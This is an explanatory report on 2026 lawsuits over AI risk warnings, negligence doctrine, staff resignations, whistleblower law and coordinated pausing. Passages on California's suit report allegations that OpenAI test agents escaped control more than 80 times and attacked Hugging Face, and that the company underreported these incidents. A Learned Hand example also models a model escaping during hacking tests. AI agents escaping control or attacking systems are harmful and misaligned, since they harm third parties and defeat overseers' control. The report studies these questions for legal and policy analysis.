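The third use is to prove foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable party in the defendant's position would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. A harm can be foreseeable even if the company never thought about it, but a company that publicly predicted the harm will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

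Judges can still exclude evidence that would prejudice a jury more than inform it. A judge might well keep Altman's remark about the end of the world from a jury deciding a case about one teenager's suicide. If a company improves its safeguards after an accident, a claimant generally can't use the improvement to prove that the company was careless before, since that would discourage companies from making repairs. But no similar rule protects a company that described the danger in advance.

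### Where a warning helps a negligence claim

To win a negligence case, a claimant has to prove every element of the claim. A specific warning helps with more of them than a general one does:

| Element | What the claimant must prove | Warning of extinction | Warning of the specific danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | The developer owed the claimant reasonable care | Some help | More help |
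| Breach | It took less care than a reasonable developer would have | Little help | Strong help if it skipped an obvious precaution |
| Cause in fact | With proper care, the harm would not have happened | None | Little |
| Proximate cause | The harm was closely enough related to the danger | Little, unless the harm is a catastrophe | Strong help |
| Damage | The claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates | None | None |

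Duty may be hard to establish because the claimant may be a stranger to the developer. In a New York case from 1928, railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and he dropped a package. It contained fireworks, which exploded and knocked some scales onto Helen Palsgraf, who was standing well down the platform. She lost because the guards could not have foreseen any danger to her. A warning that AI threatens humanity covers everyone, so it may not show that a developer should have foreseen harm to a particular claimant.

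Florida law is more generous to plaintiffs. In a 1992 case about a man whose trencher hit a buried power cable, the state's Supreme Court held that a defendant owes a duty if its conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. The details of the injury matter only for proximate cause. General warnings therefore do more to establish duty in Florida, but they still don't show that the company should have expected that kind of harm.

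The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains both types of warning. It quotes Altman's early remarks about extinction and a passage from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which admitted that the model might respond to unsafe input by "giving advice on committing crimes". The second warning is less dramatic but much more useful to Florida, which alleges that ChatGPT advised a gunman before he killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. A company can often argue that a criminal's decision broke the chain of causation between its own carelessness and the harm, but that argument is weaker if the company had foreseen that criminals would ask its product for advice.

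Even so, Florida would have to prove that the advice made a difference. If the gunman could have found the same facts in a library and would have gone ahead anyway, OpenAI's carelessness did not cause the deaths. No warning can settle that question. Warnings also don't help when the loss can't legally be compensated. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim. Cyberattacks often cause only financial losses, so many victims might have no negligence claim.

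### The Learned Hand test

The best-known way to decide how much care is enough comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge's owner should take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L:

B < P × L

Juries usually hear about "reasonable care" instead of algebra, but the formula makes it clear what a warning can change.

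Suppose a developer wants to test a model's hacking ability. There is a 2% chance that the model escapes and does $50 million of damage, so the expected loss is $1 million. A monitoring team would cost $300,000 and catch nine out of ten escapes, which prevents $900,000 of expected loss. The developer is negligent if it doesn't hire the team. Suppose a second team would also cost $300,000 and catch nine out of ten of the remaining escapes. It would prevent only another $90,000 of expected loss, so the developer can reasonably do without it.

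Suppose the developer tells the court that it thought the chance of escape was 0.2%. At that probability, even the first team would prevent only $90,000 of loss, so skipping it would be reasonable. That defence fails if the claimant finds a document in which the developer warned that the chance was several percent, and the warning decides the case because it supplies the probability.

Weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected loss stops working as a test when the loss is human extinction, because almost any precaution costs less. US agencies value preventing one death at a little over $10 million. At $10 million each, eight billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so a 10% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $8,000 trillion, roughly 70 times the world's annual output.

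Assuming a much smaller probability would not make the test workable. At one in a million, a developer should spend up to $80 billion to remove the risk, and at one in a billion, up to $80 million, but no expert witness could tell a jury which probability is right. If closing a developer worth $2 trillion costs society its full value, the test requires closing it if this lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 40,000. Amodei's estimate of the danger is 10,000 times as high as that, while LeCun would presumably say that closing the company achieves nothing.

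The burden is just as hard to measure. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more deaths, or $6 trillion at the same $10 million per life. If the loss includes future generations, it has no obvious upper limit, and the formula would require any precaution, however burdensome, against any probability of harm above zero.

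Damages can't deter a company from risking a loss far larger than it can pay, and a developer worth $2 trillion could pay for only one 40,000th of the loss from human extinction. The test works for AI accidents of an ordinary size, including very expensive ones. A court could help prevent extinction only by stopping the developer beforehand, which is what the nonprofits have asked for.

### Three suits from 2026

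Everything in the complaints is an allegation, and none of the suits has gone to trial.

| | Florida | Advocacy groups | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filed | 1 June | 12 November | 16 November |
| Defendants | OpenAI and Altman | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | OpenAI |
| Main legal theories | Deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, defective product, failure to warn, fraud, public nuisance | Unfair competition | Unfair competition, public nuisance |
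| Warnings relied on | Altman on extinction, OpenAI on advice about crimes | Statements by all five companies or their leaders | OpenAI on cyberattacks by AI |
| Remedy sought | Damages, penalties and court orders | A halt to new models | Court-ordered changes, penalties, restitution, surrender of profits |
| Company's answer | In related suits: ChatGPT is not a product | No immediate response | It is being singled out |
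| Apparent stage in early December | Back in state court, with a request for a temporary injunction | No known ruling | No known ruling |

Florida's complaint has ten counts and is the only one of the three with a negligence claim. It also alleges that OpenAI rushed safety testing to compete with Google. According to the state, OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a new model, moved up the release of GPT-4o to the day before Google's, and compressed months of safety tests into a week. Altman allegedly overruled staff who asked for more time. If Florida can prove this, it will be better evidence of carelessness than Altman's statements about extinction.

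Florida cites the extinction warnings in its claim that ChatGPT's design is defective. It argues that OpenAI and Altman knew their product could cause harm, "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity", and released it anyway. This argument is weak because Altman was talking about superhuman AI, and nobody had warned that the chatbot Floridians were using might cause human extinction.

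The case has moved slowly. In July, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reported that Florida wanted the case returned to state court. In mid-September, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that a federal judge had agreed. The parties therefore spent much of the summer on which court should hear the case. At its usual pace, OpenAI could have upgraded its flagship model twice between the filing and that decision. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida asked on 28 September for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT.

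The advocacy groups rely on the warnings most heavily. Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* in San Francisco. They quote Altman, Amodei, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, a Google DeepMind paper mentioning harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Anthropic's filing to investors. They add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Unlike a claimant who only wants to prove knowledge, the groups need the warnings to be true.

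California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, even one that has little to do with competition. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence among the practices that the complaint calls unlawful. Private claimants can't get damages under this law, and they can sue only if they have lost money or property themselves. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time resisting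 an insurer's policy, so this part of the case may survive.

California's own suit is narrower and looks stronger, because the state needs to show only that OpenAI knew AI could hack, and the company was testing that ability at the time. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its test models were dangerous, removed their safeguards and then missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI discovered the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

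The state also uses the warnings to argue that OpenAI deceived people. This argument relies on OpenAI's public assurances that it tested its models under strict control, which the state says OpenAI knew were false. Without those assurances, it would be hard to accuse a company that had warned of the risks of deception. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

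California is seeking $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation, which is how Johnson & Johnson came to owe California $302 million in a case about pelvic implants. A developer may therefore face far larger penalties under this old consumer law than under SB 53, which sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. A judge can also order changes to how the company tests its models.

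OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The spokesperson also pointed to the company's stronger safeguards and published reports. The first argument is risky, because a problem that the whole industry has identified is foreseeable. A company also isn't excused because its rivals are equally careless. Judge Learned Hand held in 1932 that tugboat owners should have carried radios even though most of the industry didn't.

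### How developers can defend themselves

Developers can argue that their warnings were opinions or predictions. This defense works well against a claim that a warning was false, since nobody can prove that Amodei's 25% was wrong. It is weak against a claim that Amodei knew of a danger, because even a mistaken prediction shows what he was worried about. It may help more with vague reassurances. Florida complains that OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission", and a court could dismiss that as something every company says.

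Free speech is a more complicated defense. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, but in 1993 the US Supreme Court held that it doesn't stop prosecutors from using a defendant's words to prove motive or intent. The same logic should let a claimant use a developer's warning to prove that it knew of the risk. A company's statements to lawmakers have extra protection because people have a right to petition the government. A court usually can't hold a company liable for lobbying, but a judge may still admit the statements as evidence if they help explain the company's other conduct.

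OpenAI can also argue that ChatGPT's answers are speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, let alone a defective one. The last point would also undermine the two strict liability counts among Florida's ten, because strict liability applies only to products.

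The best argument against using a general warning as evidence of negligence is that it isn't an admission of carelessness. Surgeons warn patients that an operation could kill them and then operate, which is negligent only if they do it badly or shouldn't have operated at all. A developer can likewise say that AI is dangerous and that it takes every reasonable precaution. The comparison is imperfect because the patient agrees to the operation and expects to benefit from it, whereas Hugging Face didn't agree to anything.

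Judges are also reluctant to regulate an industry themselves. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let states use federal nuisance law to cap power companies' greenhouse gas emissions, because Congress had given that job to the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought the legislature should make such policies. California's courts have been more willing to do so, and in 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous.

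That precedent helps the state against OpenAI, because it makes knowledge central and a warning is good evidence of knowledge. It helps the advocacy groups less. A judge can order OpenAI to isolate its test machines and check whether it has done so. But to halt new models at five companies, a judge would have to decide what counts as a new model, how safe a model must be and what to do about Chinese developers outside the court's reach. The groups can reply that no American agency has this job, so the court wouldn't be displacing a regulator. They would probably still have more success requesting specific safeguards.

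Slowing down could bring legal trouble too. In September, a group of subscribers took the opposite position from the nonprofits and brought an antitrust suit over an alleged pact to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

### Would liability silence the warnings?

If a developer's warnings help claimants in court, its lawyers will advise it to stop giving them. Suppose a developer faces a $1 billion claim that it has a 20% chance of losing if it has kept quiet about the danger and a 30% chance of losing if it has spoken openly. Speaking openly then raises its expected loss by $100 million. If it kept quiet instead, the public would lose the information without being any safer.

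The usual reply is that silence also creates liability. A manufacturer that knows, or should know, of a hidden danger in its product has to warn users. In a leading asbestos case from 1973, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, so they could not escape liability by claiming not to know of a danger that an expert would have known. In the example above, if the company stayed silent and internal emails showing that it had known raised its chance of losing to 35%, silence would cost it $50 million more on average than speaking.

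The duty to warn in product law gives AI developers a reason to disclose dangers that users can do something about. Florida alleges in its complaint that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or cause behavioral addiction in teenagers, and a parent could act on such a warning. Altman's public remarks about extinction would not satisfy that duty. But product law has never clearly required a company to tell the world that its whole industry might end in disaster, so those warnings are the easiest for a cautious lawyer to persuade a chief executive to drop.

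A warning also doesn't excuse a company from making its product safer when it reasonably can. Otherwise a developer could publish a long list of dangers and fix none of them. A company that is afraid to write about a danger may stop looking for it, which is worse than knowing about it and not publishing it.

Nobody yet has a good measure of how much liability has changed what developers say. Anthropic's share filing was guarded about extinction, but its lawyers had other reasons to be careful, and a month later Amodei published another essay about the dangers of AI. Laws such as SB 53 reduce any such effect by making some disclosures compulsory.

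Aviation law offers a possible compromise. A claimant in a damages suit can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause of a crash, though the underlying facts remain available. Congress could give similar protection to a developer's confidential reports of accidents and near misses. Protecting every public warning would be a mistake, because a company could then make itself harder to sue by announcing what it knew.

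### The comparison with tobacco

AI developers have warned publicly about the risks of their products, whereas cigarette makers, to whom critics often compare them, publicly denied that theirs was dangerous even though they knew it was. In January 1954 the tobacco companies published a full-page newspaper advertisement denying that there was proof that smoking caused lung cancer. The general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote privately in 1963 that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive, and leaked documents soon showed what the industry had known.

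For four decades before that, almost every smoker who sued had lost. The documents helped to change this, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. The documents were damaging because they contradicted what the companies had told the public. Altman and Amodei published their fears, so a claimant can easily prove they knew of the danger but will find it much harder to accuse them of hiding it.

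Disclosing a risk can even help a defendant. Cigarette packs in the United States have carried health warnings since 1966, and tobacco companies told juries that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it. An AI developer might argue the same about its customers, but not about people who never used its products, who would also be harmed in the disasters that developers describe.

California's case against OpenAI resembles the tobacco cases more than the extinction quotations do, because it concerns a gap between what the company told the public and what it knew. The state alleges that OpenAI disclosed the general danger but not most of its own failures. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over internal documents. These may show that its leaders were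 more worried than they admitted, as in the tobacco cases, or that they were less worried and used the warnings to impress people. Evidence that they were less worried would weaken the warnings as proof that the company knew of the danger, but it would be awkward for OpenAI to explain to a jury.

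## Warnings and resignations by staff

Employees usually know what a developer is doing long before any regulator or court does, and they can refuse to help. Many of them share their leaders' fears. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. Staff who want to hold a company to its warnings have five main options:

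| Route | What it can cost the company | What holds employees back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objecting internally | Delay, and a written record that may surface in court | Managers can overrule them |
| Informing a regulator | An investigation or a fine | Few rules to report a breach of, narrow legal protection |
| Speaking publicly | Reputation, customers, recruits | Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, fear of dismissal |
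| Leaving | Scarce skills and bad publicity | Unvested shares, visas, fear that a replacement would care less |
| Refusing work together | Delay to the next model | The difficulty of organizing, weak legal protection |

Shares are a large part of a researcher's pay and vest over time, so someone who leaves early forfeits the unvested shares. A researcher on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor. One resignation also seldom slows a company with thousands of employees.

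Staff have more power when they threaten to resign together than when they leave individually. Such a threat got Altman reinstated at OpenAI in 2023. It is still the most impressive display of staff power at a frontier developer, and the staff used it against the board that was supposed to supervise him.

### The OpenAI departures of 2024

In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team got only 1% or 2%, according to a New Yorker investigation summarized by Tech Brew. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*).

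That same month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and threatening to cancel their vested shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, had refused, risking shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman apologized within days. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and released most former employees from the promise.

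On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
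- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had already largely granted the first request. The last is the hardest for any company to accept, and no frontier developer appears to have accepted it in full. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on OpenAI researchers who wanted to publish work on the risks of advanced AI. The writer gwern points out that, as of July 2025, OpenAI could still stop former employees from selling their vested shares. Until the company lists on a stock exchange, that power could matter nearly as much as the power to cancel the shares.

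### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect, and also in whether they cover a danger that breaks no law:

| Law | Who | What they can report | To whom | Remedies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues | Court orders, legal fees |
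| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected breaches of any law | Government bodies, certain managers and colleagues | Reinstatement, damages, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Connecticut's employee speech law | All employees | Matters of public concern | Anyone | Damages, including punitive damages, and legal fees |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, since 2 August 2026 | The company or a regulator, and the public in some cases | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
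| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, or serious dangers to public safety, public health or national security | Federal officials, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates. But its protection from retaliation is narrow. It probably covers employees who write safety reports but not those who train models, even though the people training models may notice a problem first. It also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

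Connecticut has an older law, not written with AI in mind, that protects public speech by employees of private companies. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court held that this protection can cover speech that is part of the job, if it concerns serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. An employer can still discipline someone whose speech substantially interferes with their work or their working relationship with the company. Few frontier researchers work in Connecticut, so the law is mainly useful as a model for legislation elsewhere.

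The EU lets a whistleblower go public if a regulator has failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Once the whistleblower has shown that they made a report and were then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had another reason for the treatment. These protections are generous, but much of the work on frontier models happens outside the EU, in California and London.

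Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report a danger even if the danger is not illegal, which would cover the gap described in the 2024 letter. Congress appears not to have passed the bill by early December 2026.

For now, American securities law may offer the best incentive to report. Anyone who gives the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. On a $100 million penalty, that is $10 million to $30 million, enough to replace a lot of unvested shares. But the SEC protects investors, so an employee could report that a prospectus hid a danger, not that the company described the danger accurately and went ahead anyway.

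### What 1,134 employees asked for

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 needed little legal protection because their bosses agreed with them. The statement asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

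SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on the day of publication, 28 July. A copy of the list from that day shows that 267 of them, almost a quarter, were anonymous. The total rose to 1,224 by the next day and to more than 1,300 by September.

The open letter's signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Of the first 1,134 signatures, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. He also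 noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

The signatories' comments show that they didn't have to agree on much to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, while John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing a mechanism themselves.

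Hardly any of the comments criticize the writer's own employer. In one exception, Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI at some point and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Neither company promised to do anything if the government declined. The signatories didn't promise anything either, and they didn't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI therefore didn't contradict the petition its chief scientist had signed when, on 28 August, it began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

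Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. He thought the statement was far too soft. He wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is softer than the danger warrants, but thinks a stronger statement would have lost important signatures.

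Mowshowitz is probably right about the wording. In an assurance game, a list of senior people at rival companies who all want the option to slow down should make each company more confident that the others would use it, as Jeff Klingner of Google argued in his comment. But the list is better evidence of what researchers would like than of what their companies will do, and the statement puts no pressure on a chief executive who also signs it.

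### The resignations

By February 2026, people had been leaving frontier developers over safety for years. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week that month, some of them over ethical concerns. One was Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who warned that "the world is in peril".

Jacob Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention. Coxon, a 27-year-old who specialized in pretraining, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". By the next day, X had counted more than 115 million views of the post.

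Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of a race, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected the pressure to make companies cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence of what an informed insider feared rather than of any particular wrongdoing.

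Coxon also gave up shares by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees receive none until they have worked there for six. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had attacked OpenAI too. His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as marketing.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also said the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace the release of powerful models. The company therefore accepted much of what Coxon feared and disagreed mainly over whether it was reasonable to continue in the meantime.

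David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI soon afterward, knew more about how the company judged its own products. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's culture was broken and that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wrote that OpenAI's method of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. He wanted the kind of rigor expected at a nuclear power plant.

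OpenAI answered that it keeps improving its safety measures. That may well be true, but Robinson was criticizing the practice of improving safeguards after each failure. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Colleagues thinking about talking to a journalist would probably have noticed the dismissals, though there is no reported connection with Robinson's departure.

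### Should worried employees leave?

Five days after Robinson's essay, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained (Bengio, 2026). He admitted that for years he had believed what he needed to believe to continue his own work. He accepted that insiders have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship.

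Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he runs that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He told readers that it needed people like them. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but LawZero may not have room for everyone he was asking to resign.

The people most likely to follow his advice are those one might most want to stay. If 100 of a developer's 1,000 researchers leave, all from its safety staff of 200, the company loses 10% of its researchers but half of its safety staff. Their departure makes things safer only if the company can't release models without them. Robinson's case suggests that it can, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the month after his essay appeared. Coxon, by contrast, trained models, so Anthropic lost some of its ability to race when he left.

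Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who thinks AI could destroy humanity, joined an AI developer instead of leaving one, and explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but he showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. This is a small example of the independence employees give up, even at a company that tolerates criticism.

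Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the outside evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he describes former colleagues as trapped, because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton doubts that governments will restrain AI while the public can't see what happens inside the companies, so he wants independent assessors to report on it. For safety researchers, joining an evaluator seems better than simply quitting, because their knowledge stays in use. But confidentiality agreements limit what former employees can share, and METR can hire only so many people.

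### Stopping work together

The best precedent for a collective refusal is the 2018 protest at Google against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. The protest led Google to let the contract lapse in 2019, but Palantir took over the work and the Pentagon continued the project.

Staff have had less success since then. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with Israel. In April 2026, hundreds of Google's AI researchers asked the company to refuse classified military work (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026), but Google signed a deal for such work.

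In May 2026, Google DeepMind employees in Britain voted to join a union. They want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. If Google refuses, they may hold "research strikes", in which staff keep making minor updates but quietly avoid work that would significantly improve products such as Gemini. Their main concern is military use rather than the pace of AI, but the same tactic could slow work on a dangerous model. A strike that management can't detect would do little to alert the public, who would also find it hard to notice.

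A proposal from the same month addressed the race directly by asking researchers at all the leading developers to sign a conditional pledge. They would stop advancing AI for a set number of months once enough of their peers had signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would show how many had signed at each company, without naming the companies. The idea came partly from biologists who had agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because the result might be uncontrollable.

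A conditional pledge to stop work appeals to researchers because nobody has to sacrifice anything until many others are ready to do the same. This is another assurance game, with researchers as the players. But because signing requires no sacrifice, the pledge is easy to break. Suppose 300 people promise to stop once 300 have signed, but each expects only 70% of the others, about 210 people, to follow through. If that is too few to be worth losing a job over, they may all stay at work. Raising the trigger to 430 would lead about 300 people to stop at the same rate, but 430 signers are harder to recruit.

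There are practical obstacles too:

- The website would have to confirm where signatories work without exposing them to their employers, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to do that.
- People who walked out could lose their income, their shares and, in the United States, their right to stay. American labor law protects employees who stop work together over pay or working conditions, but it may not protect a stoppage over a danger to the general public.
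- Researchers in China would face greater government scrutiny.
- The leading American developers are so close together that a long stoppage that left one of them out could simply give it the lead. SpaceX's absence from the July statement is a bad sign.

Nobody appears to have launched the pledge. Even a failed attempt could show how many of the people who signed a statement about pacing would give up a few months' salary for it.

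### Have staff warnings changed what companies do?

The clearest success came in 2024, when Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and the publicity led OpenAI to back down within days over its exit agreements. Keeping the agreements would have lost OpenAI the trust of its remaining staff. But the change affected how the company treated former employees, not how fast it built AI.

There is much less evidence that staff warnings and resignations slow development. Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from frontier developers since 2023, and the developers kept releasing better models throughout. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI published its plans for safety cases five days before Robinson's essay appeared, so the essay can't have prompted them, though Robinson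 may have argued for something similar while he worked there.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is the best candidate for a change caused by a staff resignation, since it came about two months after Coxon resigned and no incident prompted it. But Amodei had been asking for slower development since at least July, and the company also had security reasons for the delay. Coxon may have made the decision easier or quicker, but nobody has shown that he caused it.

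Staff probably have more influence through their choice of employer. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima. When skilled researchers are scarce, a company has a reason to keep such a reputation. It may therefore drop a reckless plan before anyone resigns over it, and outsiders would rarely hear about it.

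Lovely expects researchers to lose this leverage once AI can do their work, because companies could then replace their scarcest employees with computer chips. If so, the danger that most worried the July signatories would also make it easier for their employers to ignore them.

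## Offers to slow down if rivals do the same

The heads of frontier developers have mostly responded to calls for restraint by offering to slow down if their rivals do the same. In 2026 both Amodei and Hassabis said that a slower pace would be safer but that they couldn't slow down alone, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race*. A serious offer has to specify who must join, what they would limit, what would trigger the limit, how others would verify compliance, and what would happen to a company that cheated. A 2023 proposal answered more of these questions than the companies did when they took up the idea in 2026.

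### An early design

In the scheme that Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They resume once they have analyzed the danger and taken adequate precautions. The scheme has four versions, from the loosest to the strictest:

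- Pausing is voluntary, and only public pressure enforces it.
- Developers agree with one another to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests everyone's models, and all the developers pause if any model fails.
- The law requires both the tests and the pauses.

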